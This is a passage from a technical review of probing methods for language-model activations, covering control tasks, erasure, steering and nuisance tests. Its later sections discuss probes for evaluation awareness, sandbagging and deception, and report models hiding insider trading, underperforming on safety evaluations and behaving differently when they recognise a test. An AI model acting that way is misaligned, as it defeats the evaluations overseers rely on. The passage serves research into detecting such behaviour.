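Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because a probe can more easily identify the word from that layer. Control tasks work best for properties of single words. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to design one for a property of a whole sentence.

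### What the control task also measures

Subtracting the control accuracy makes sense if that accuracy depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by running a control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and then with random ones. With random weights, the accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. The trained model's activations evidently helped the probes memorise the control labels, perhaps by making words easier to tell apart. Low selectivity may therefore be partly due to the model.

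Li and colleagues also tried doing without a separate probe, by training a prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the part of speech. The table shows by how many percentage points each method's accuracy exceeded two baselines.

| Method | Accuracy on trained GPT-2 | Lead over control task | Lead over randomised GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 19.8 | 81.1 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 24.4 | 46.1 |
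| Linear probe | 89.6% | 40.8 | 50.7 |

The prefix method looks worst against one baseline and best against the other. The control task measures how much a method can memorise from these activations, and the randomised model measures how well the method would do if GPT-2 had learned nothing. A researcher who reports only one baseline can make the same result look good or bad, depending on which one they choose.

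### Information that is present but hard to extract

A more basic objection comes from information theory. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that if the activations preserve the whole text, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Suppose a model cannot add, but its activations record the numbers 23 and 34. A large probe could learn addition from examples and output 57. Its accuracy would be perfect even though the model did none of the adding.

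Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most complex probe to estimate how much information the activations hold. That is correct for measuring information, but successful decoding then shows very little about the model, since much of the same information is already in the text. It is usually more useful to know how much processing the probe must do to extract the information.

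Voita and Titov proposed description-length probing to measure this, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. One way to calculate it is to add up the bits needed to send each label just before the receiver's probe trains on it, as in the earlier method for telling a revealed ability from a taught one.

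Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally common values, so each label takes 1 bit to encode when the probe is guessing. On model A, the probe guesses for the first 50 labels, and each of the rest takes only 0.2 bits. On model B, it guesses for the first 600 labels before reaching the same 0.2 bits per label.

- model A: 50 × 1 + 950 × 0.2 = 240 bits
- model B: 600 × 1 + 400 × 0.2 = 680 bits

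Both probes are equally accurate, but the property is much easier to extract from model A. Similarly, a probe that had to learn addition would probably need far more bits than one that only had to find a sum the model had already computed. Measuring description length therefore answers the information-theoretic objection without banning strong probes. The description length still depends on the type of probe and the data, so comparisons are fair only if both stay the same. Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it had a short description length.

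Restricting the probe to a weighted sum does not solve the problem by itself. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a large enough network with random weights makes almost any smoothly varying property linearly decodable. In the paper's simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers. Once a random network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers from it almost perfectly, just as well as from a trained network.

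They suggest three further checks:

- Predict the activations from the property, instead of the other way round. In networks with 1,024 units, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, and 99% in a network trained to output them with a penalty on large weights.
- See whether the property lies along the main directions in which the activations vary.
- Train the probe on one kind of input and test it on another.

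Six pretrained vision models fell between the random network and the ideal one. For language models, the third check seems the most useful. A language model has to represent many things at once, so tense could account for a tiny share of the variation in its activations and still be easy for later layers to use. But a tense probe that works on news stories and fails on dialogue has probably not found a general representation of tense.

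### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not predict the property from the activations at that layer and token with that much training data. Changing any one of these might make the probe succeed.

Some probes use only the difference between two groups' average activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these probes miss properties that do not affect the average. For example, if one group's values are all 0 and the other's are half +1 and half −1, both averages are 0, even though the groups are easy to tell apart. Too little data can also hide a difference, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives a way to estimate how many examples it takes to compare probes.

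*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a probe failure that at first looked convincing. Gemma-4-31B had to choose between two actions, each starting a different route through a small map described in the prompt. The probe's task was to identify a place on the route the model had *not* chosen, using the activations from just before the answer. Maps came in pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. The probe was correct on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice.

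The probe's failure to identify the rejected route does not show that the model doesn't represent it. In further checks, the probe could not even identify places that the prompt linked directly to the *chosen* action. The place names were random labels, and the probe represented them by vectors taken out of context, which made them very hard to match. Linear probes worked well for other properties, and predicted the model's choice from its activations with 97% to 100% accuracy.

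Sion redesigned the task and added a positive control, in which the probe had to identify the first place on the chosen route from twelve candidates. A failure on the rejected route would count only if the probe got at least 80% right on this control.

| | Positive control | Rejected route (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 39.9% | 47.9% |
| More data and a different layer | 88.6% | 52.1% (p = 0.18) |

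Sion classed the first attempt as inconclusive. The second is better evidence, because the probe had detected something similar. Even so, accuracy on the rejected route rose to 70.3% when the rules that differed between the two maps came earlier in the prompt, where they could also affect the activations for the place names. A claim that the model "does not represent" the rejected route would therefore have been too broad.

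### Planting a known signal

A positive control shows that a probe can detect *some* property, but that property may be much easier to detect than the one in question. To find out how faint a signal the probe can detect, researchers can plant one:

1. Choose a random direction in the activations and a strength.
2. Take examples that have nothing to do with the property and add the signal to half of them.
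3. Train the probe to tell the two halves apart, with the same settings and amount of data as in the real experiment.
4. Repeat with other directions and strengths.

A probe's sensitivity at a given signal strength is the share of runs in which it detects a signal planted at that strength. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a linear probe detected a signal planted by deliberately changing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 95.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of how networks train, increased the strength of the planted signal in steps. Its test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data, so its negative result cannot rule out weaker signals.

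Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of test matters in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. They asked whether signals inside image models help predict the models' mistakes, beyond what the models' outputs already reveal. The table shows how often three tests reported a signal in one of their set-ups, both when a faint signal was planted and when there was none.

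| Test | Signal planted | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| Probe comparison, standard settings | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Probe comparison, corrected settings | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Permutation test | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The standard comparison detected 80% of signals, but it also gave false alarms in more than half of the runs without a signal. The correction removed all of the false alarms and all of the detections, so a negative result from the corrected comparison is no evidence that a signal this faint is absent. The permutation test compares the real result with results obtained after shuffling the internal signals among examples. If we take its rates at face value, a negative result is 0.45 times as likely when a signal is present as when it is absent, which lowers the probability of a signal from 50% to 31%.

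Testing a probe on a planted signal measures its sensitivity only to that kind of signal. A probe that reliably detects a shift in one direction could still miss information that takes a more complicated form.

### Removing the information

A property can be easy to decode even when it is useless to the model. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where one property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what effect that has.

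In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, they remove the property and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues give the formula for removing a single direction, where h is the vector of activations and w the probe's weights:

new h = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) × w

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The tense probe from the start has weights 2, −1 and 0. For the vector 0.2, −1.0, 0.5, h · w is 1.4 and w · w is 5, so the researcher subtracts 0.28 times the weights from the vector. The new vector is −0.36, −0.72, 0.5, and its weighted sum is zero. The same procedure gives a weighted sum of zero for every other sentence, so the probe can no longer distinguish past from present.

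After a probe's direction is deleted, a new probe may still be able to decode the same information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a vector that stores the same value twice, (y, y). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. This also happened in real networks. In one trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe still decoded the depth perfectly. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion, which takes very little compute.

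Linear erasure is more thorough than removing a single direction. Researchers delete the probe's direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba, a pretrained model, to track whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed one direction and almost all of it after full erasure. Someone who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need the information.

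Erasing everything a linear probe can detect may still leave the information in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. If behaviour does not change after the erasure, the model may also have another way to compute the same answer.

Erasure can also remove more than the property being tested. Deleting many directions may harm a model regardless of what they represent, so Jiang compared each erasure with deleting the same number of random directions. The two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the property was erased, but less than 3% when random directions were deleted. This rules out general damage, but not damage to another specific concept. A probe may have also learned a feature that accompanied the property in its training data, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, and deleting the probe's direction would then remove some of both.

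Some researchers change the information instead of deleting it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews an experiment that altered how BERT, an early language model, encoded the boundaries of relative clauses. The results suggest that BERT uses those boundaries to choose between singular and plural verbs, as English grammar requires. This evidence is more specific than a general drop in accuracy, because the researchers could predict which way the errors should go.

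A removal experiment also needs a good probe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes deleting directions that predicted whether a model would give up its answer. Deleting directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Deleting one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a statistically significant score clearly did not guarantee that deletion would have an effect.

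### Steering along the probe's direction

Researchers can also test use by adding more of a direction while the model runs:

new h = h + α × v

Here v is the direction and α is the strength. If the model uses the property, positive and negative values of α should change its behaviour in opposite ways, and random directions of the same length should have little effect.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tried this with a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper, and fewer once they have closed the account. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated "still open" from "closed" situations, including in new prompts written by another model. They then steered the model along this direction while it decided how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

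The median bet did not change at any of the five strengths. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, so the direction did not control the bets. They concluded that a direction can be readable without controlling behaviour.

Their positive control weakens this conclusion. They also asked the model directly whether each situation was open or closed. Steering strongly towards "closed" raised the share of "closed" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed close to 50%. Steering that barely changes answers to a direct question about the property would probably not change bets either, even if the model used the property when betting. The control was also imperfect because some prompts repeated the instructions. The experiment shows that this intervention did not work, but not that the model ignores the distinction.

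A clear change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once, or work through a different mechanism from the one researchers have in mind. Strong steering can also disrupt the output. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, nearly half of the answers to one group of prompts broke the required format at one steering strength.

The label on the direction may also be wrong. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that classifies factual statements as true or false. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers, split its activations into thousands of smaller features, and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and deleting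 random ones changed 1%. In five repeats with 23 features deleted at a time, the figures were closer, at 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%.

So the model did use part of what the probe had found. But in one test on 800 statements, where the model was told to give wrong answers, deleting the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues think the features carry evidence that a statement is true. A model that followed the instruction would answer "True" when a statement seemed false, so deleting evidence of truth should have produced more "True" answers. The shift towards "False" fits better with features that merely favour the *word* "True". This is not conclusive, because the model followed the instruction only partly, and 40% of its answers were correct before any deletion.

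## Testing whether a probe follows a surface cue

A probe for truth can respond partly to the word "True" and still have a high AUROC. Klein gives a two-line proof that accuracy cannot rule this out. For a restaurant review, let T be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + αN, where α is strictly between 0 and 1. The second probe gives every good-service review at least 1 and every bad-service review at most α, so both probes rank all good-service reviews above all bad-service ones and have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting a review to praise the food instead of criticising it changes only the second probe's score.

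The food is a nuisance attribute here, a feature that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it in the data. Control tasks do not detect whether a probe relies on a nuisance attribute, because they measure how much the probe can memorise.

### How to look for a nuisance

A researcher who has trained a probe for good service could check it in six steps:

1. List the features that might stand in for the target, such as praise for the food, the length of the review or words like "not".
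2. Cross each feature with the target. For food, this means collecting reviews with all four combinations of good or bad service and good or bad food.
3. Test the probe on the reviews in which service and food conflict.
4. Rewrite some reviews so that only the food changes, and see how far the score moves.
5. Compare this with placebo edits, such as replacing neutral words with synonyms, because almost any edit moves the score a little.
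6. Train a new probe on data in which food and service are uncorrelated, and repeat the tests.

Step 4 gives a measure of nuisance sensitivity:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only the nuisance changes / gap between the average scores of the two target classes

The researcher measures the gap on data in which the target and the nuisance are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means changing the nuisance has no average effect on the score, while 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

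The table applies these tests to three imaginary probes. The third gives food more weight than service.

| Test | T | T + 0.6N | T + 1.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC when food and service agree in 90% of reviews | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| AUROC when they agree in 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| AUROC on conflicting reviews only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nuisance sensitivity | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The third probe looks almost perfect on data with the usual correlation, but it ranks every conflicting review the wrong way round. The second probe responds to food too weakly to change the order of the conflicting reviews, so the researcher also needs the edits to detect this.

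### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivities

Klein ran these tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each of four settings, Klein sampled the training data so that the nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time, then trained 70 standard linear probes using different layers and fitting methods. The table shows the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

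| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service, in restaurant reviews | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in short biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, in Amazon reviews | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion, in Amazon reviews | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

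In the most extreme case, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Choosing a more accurate probe did not reliably reduce this sensitivity, as the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting and model.

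Checking that a probe responds to its target also doesn't show whether it follows a surface cue. When the edits changed the service instead of the food, all the restaurant probes with near-best accuracy responded about as strongly as they should (0.84 to 1.19), but their sensitivity to food ranged from about zero to 0.89.

The two Amazon settings show that the probes' sensitivity comes from correlations in their own training data. Klein made both nuisances, negation and the first person, agree with the target 90% of the time, and the probes were more sensitive to the first person. Natural associations alone would have made them more sensitive to negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the first person is about equally common in both.

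Retraining on uncorrelated data removed most of the effect. Among the probes with near-best accuracy, sensitivity fell to within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and the first person, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for food on Qwen. The food edits raised some scores and lowered others, so these changes partly cancel in the average. The typical size of the shift was still 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits. This may be partly because the directions for good food and good service are similar in the model's activations, so a probe for one also responds somewhat to the other.

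A researcher who can't write edits can still choose a better probe by labelling the nuisance and picking the probe that does best on the conflicting cases. Klein compared this with the usual choice of the most accurate probe. A third option added probes from which Klein had first removed the direction associated with the nuisance. The figures are nuisance sensitivities on Qwen:

| Nuisance | Most accurate probe | Best on conflicts | Best on conflicts, with nuisance removal allowed |
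|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

This improvement lowered average AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.012, but it is incomplete, as the food row shows. Conflicting cases are also a poor test by themselves, so the probe has to do well on ordinary data too. In the conflicting reviews, bad food always comes with good service, so a probe that scored reviews higher for bad food, regardless of service, would rank all of them correctly.

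The edits are the weakest part of the study. Klein used an edit only if two language models accepted it, and they accepted 93% of the gender edits but only 41% of the food edits. Including the rejected food edits would have increased the sensitivities but barely changed the ranking of the probes. Klein also planted errors in the Amazon edits to test the two models. Both missed 6% to 8% of the reversed opinions and 16% to 18% of the changes in the strength of an opinion. A probe that passes could also still be sensitive to nuisances that nobody tested.

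### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers have built probes to detect evaluation awareness, commonly by training them to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. These differ in format as well as purpose, because benchmark questions often follow a rigid template with lettered options.

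In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by giving Llama-3.1-8B both tests and ordinary requests, each in benchmark and casual formats. A language model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, keeping their content. The casual tests were the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. Devbunova trained a standard probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test.

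| Prompts | Standard probe: share called evaluation | Paired probe: share called evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned what a benchmark question looks like. Devbunova ruled out length and tone as explanations. The benchmark questions and ordinary requests had matching lengths, and rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without a template had almost no effect. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of an earlier version of the template rewrites as evaluations, because some of them accidentally included answers. Removing the answers raised the figure to about 94%.

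In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the same prompts were evaluations. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, so the models' own answers seem to depend on format too. Some of the drop may come from the labels, though, because the opening line of a conversation gives little sign that it belongs to a test.

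### What the repaired probe may have learned

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that paired training stopped the probe from relying on format, but not that the probe learned to detect evaluations. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the rest, so every test prompt came from a dataset also used in training. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, a single collection of chatbot conversations. A probe that recognised typical ShareGPT content could have produced every result in the right-hand column. The rewritten requests also shared their content with the originals, so unless the split kept each pair together, some of the test content also appeared in the training data.

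The probe flags 100% of the MuTual prompts, which also suggests that it follows a surface cue. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation of a casual evaluation. They are short opening lines without the question that would make them a test, so the probe has probably learned to recognise the dataset.

Devbunova tested both probes on 920 harmful requests from two new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. If every benchmark request counts as an evaluation, the paired probe missed them all. But a bare harmful request looks much like something a real user might send, and the right label for the model's internal state is unclear.

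Testing a probe on datasets it has never seen can reveal failures that new examples from its training datasets do not. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. On Gemma-3-27B, one probe was 99.4% accurate on new examples from its training datasets. But it labelled nearly all requests from unfamiliar datasets harmless, detecting 0.0% and 1.2% of the requests in two malicious sets and correctly passing 89.8% of those in a harmless set.

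Part of that collapse could come from the cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. A probe might give all requests in the new data low scores but still rank malicious ones above harmless ones. The AUROC on that data would show whether the ranking holds.

The obvious test for the paired probe is therefore to leave out one dataset at a time, train on the rest, and report the AUROC and error rates on the one left out. This requires several datasets on each side. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes for malicious requests, uses 29 datasets. For evaluation awareness, the harder part is finding casual prompts that really are evaluations.

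Testing whether a probe follows a surface cue requires prompts from new sources, because rewording the existing prompts can leave the cue in place. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains synthetic questions labelled as testing and real user requests labelled as deployment. When they rewrote the test prompts, Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They concluded that the model still represents the difference internally. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows why this is weak evidence. A classifier that only counted words separated the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for testing and "write" for deployment. These differences can survive rewording because the test prompts still ask for a choice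 between options, while the user requests still ask for things like an email. Running the word-counting classifier on the rewritten prompts would show how much of the probes' performance the words alone could explain.

### Removing the telling words

Another way to test whether a probe relies on a surface cue is to delete the cue from the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for three behaviours: sandbagging, flattering the user and bias. The text often revealed the behaviour, for example in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out those passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

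The probes could reasonably use these passages, since an instruction to do badly on a test is strong evidence of sandbagging. But a person could find that instruction by reading the text, and researchers want probes mainly for cases where the text reveals nothing. The same study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance (0.5), compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. The bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74.

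Deleting text can also lower a probe's performance just by making its input unusual. As with edits, researchers can control for this by deleting irrelevant passages of the same length from other examples and comparing the drops in performance.

Replacing the telling content avoids leaving gaps in the text. Wang and colleagues kept the structure of malicious requests but made them harmless, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B probe classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests as harmless. After a language model paraphrased those versions, the probe classified 96.0% as harmless. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of the AdvBench requests. But a probe that classified every unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also score well on the paraphrases, so a complete test would include paraphrased malicious requests too.

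Probes can also react to single words. On harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process, Wang and colleagues' probes gave false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes did clearly better than the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, so they had picked up something more. But on an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

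The largest effect of removing words comes from *The Illusion of Intent*, a study of probes for malicious intent, where removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The study also proposes training on pairs of prompts that use the same vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, one prompt might be about opening the lock on one's own shed and the other about opening the lock on a neighbour's. In a pilot, probes trained this way did substantially better on such pairs than standard probes.

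### Why 0.10 is not the same as no information

After the deletions, the activations still separated the two classes well, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the harmless prompt scored higher than the malicious one in 90% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.90. If the probe's scores carried no information about the class, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

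This can happen when a probe gives a small negative weight to another feature of malicious prompts. Suppose the probe adds 3 points for a telling word and subtracts 1 point if the prompt is long. Suppose also that all the malicious prompts are long and contain a telling word, while the harmless ones have neither feature.

| | Malicious | Harmless | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
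| Telling words removed | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

Length separates the classes perfectly in both rows, but the telling words hid its negative weight as long as they were there.

Reversing the sign would not repair this probe, because it would raise the AUROC on the shortened text from 0 to 1 but lower it on the full text from 1 to 0. A researcher also needs labelled examples of each kind of text to know which sign to use. *Testing the Test* (2026) makes a similar argument about anomaly detectors, whose rankings reverse for some types of anomaly and not for others. Raising the AUROC above 0.5 in one reversed case doesn't make the benchmark reliable.

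Reversals can also occur in unedited text. In another setting, Klein trained probes for toxic online comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on data with the same correlation as in training. On the conflicting cases, the probes with near-best accuracy scored between 0.29 and 0.43. They ranked a harmless comment that mentioned one of these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither in 57% to 71% of pairs, which testing only on data with the training correlation would not have revealed.

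### One concept, 36 wordings

Researchers build some evaluation-awareness probes without training on benchmark questions. They put two introductions before the same text, one announcing an evaluation and one suggesting ordinary use, and subtract the average activations under one from the average under the other. The difference is a direction, and they score new prompts by how far each prompt's activations lie along it. Using the same text in both conditions seems to solve the problem of differing sources, although researchers still have to choose the wording of the introductions.

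Noël wrote six introductions of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs. If the direction captured a general notion of evaluation, the choice of pair should hardly have mattered. Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two directions made from the same wording but different texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two made from different wordings averaged 0.37.

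The wording could also change whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Noël computed the correlation between score and size for four Qwen2.5 models, using each of the 36 pairs of evaluation and ordinary-use wordings. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. It ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and the results of both earlier studies fell within that range. Changing only the ordinary-use wording could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

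Four models are very few for a correlation, so some of this spread could have been chance. To check, Noël split the scoring prompts in half. Wordings that gave a rising trend on one half generally did so on the other. Two other model families also gave both rising and falling trends.

Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between the models. Scoring more prompts, the usual way to get a steadier measurement, would barely help here. Noël used a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how consistently the scores would rank the models. The conventional minimum is 0.80.

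| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One wording, one sample of scoring prompts | 0.018 |
| One wording, unlimited scoring prompts | 0.021 |
| Unlimited wordings, one sample of scoring prompts | 0.541 |

Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs at least nine wordings, assuming models really differ as much as their published scores do. The figures depend on the models, since reliability with a single wording varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

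The usual scoring method makes weak directions look better than they are. It measures how far the AUROC is from 0.5, so a reversed ranking of 0.3 counts as much as a correct one of 0.7. It then reports the largest distance at any layer, and with dozens of layers, even a meaningless direction will score well at some layer. Noël made meaningless directions by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation. On average, they reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that one earlier study had published for four models.

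Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, kept the sign and compared their results with a random direction. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though it fell below 0.5 at several others. The random direction did not account for the separation. But the test compared real user conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark, so the direction could still be tracking the source of the prompt.

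### Checking probes prompt by prompt

All of these studies label a prompt by its source or wording, which doesn't show whether the model took that particular prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got closer to measuring this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard knowledge benchmark, and in 14.8% of answers to real user prompts. When the instructions stated that the prompt was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared from both sets of answers.

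The researchers then tried ten probes that predicted the sign from activations before the answer. All ten were built on the original model, which had never learned the code. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The four probes made from contrasting introductions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

One of those four probes had an AUROC of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard. Every prompt in that benchmark began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Across all four sets, the probe's median AUROC was 0.485.

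The section sign is also an imperfect label. Its appearance was moderately correlated with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (0.42), but not with the model's suspicions that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A probe that accurately detected only those suspicions would therefore have scored badly here.

On real user prompts, the direction that had done so well on BIG-Bench Hard predicted the sign no better than chance (0.477). Yet when Donnelly and colleagues pushed the model's activations along it at six layers, the share of answers with the sign rose from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.9%. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that their directions barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention being tested, but steering along them made such mentions more common. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour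 without being useful for detecting it, perhaps because a strong push moves the activations much further than ordinary prompts do. So a successful steering experiment does not show that a probe's readings on individual prompts are right.

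## A worked case: probes for lying and deception

An evaluator with a reliable lie detector could ask a model whether it was sandbagging and check the answer. Several teams have tried to build one from probes, and others have looked for ways those probes fail.

### The first results

Many later studies test a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. They trained it on simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each fact appears twice as the model's reply, once after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens of the reply, so the activations come from before the sentence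 has become true or false. Because the words are the same both times, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on replies that Llama 3.3 70B had written itself. In some, the model hid insider trading. In others, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation or played a character with a reason to lie. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, so what it learned from factual statements apparently carried over to these kinds of deception.

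The researchers themselves cautioned that the probe might partly detect text *about* deception, because it reacted much less to ordinary requests than to the deception scenarios. That difference also makes the 1% false-alarm rate a poor guide to how often the probe would flag an honest reply about insider trading. GPT-4o did about as well just by reading the transcripts, so the tests did not show that the probe could find lies that a reader would miss.

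A mistake in the released code also raised the share of lies caught. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the code did not set the cut-off as the original paper described. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens. When they based the cut-off on whole replies, the share of lies caught in the role-play setting fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

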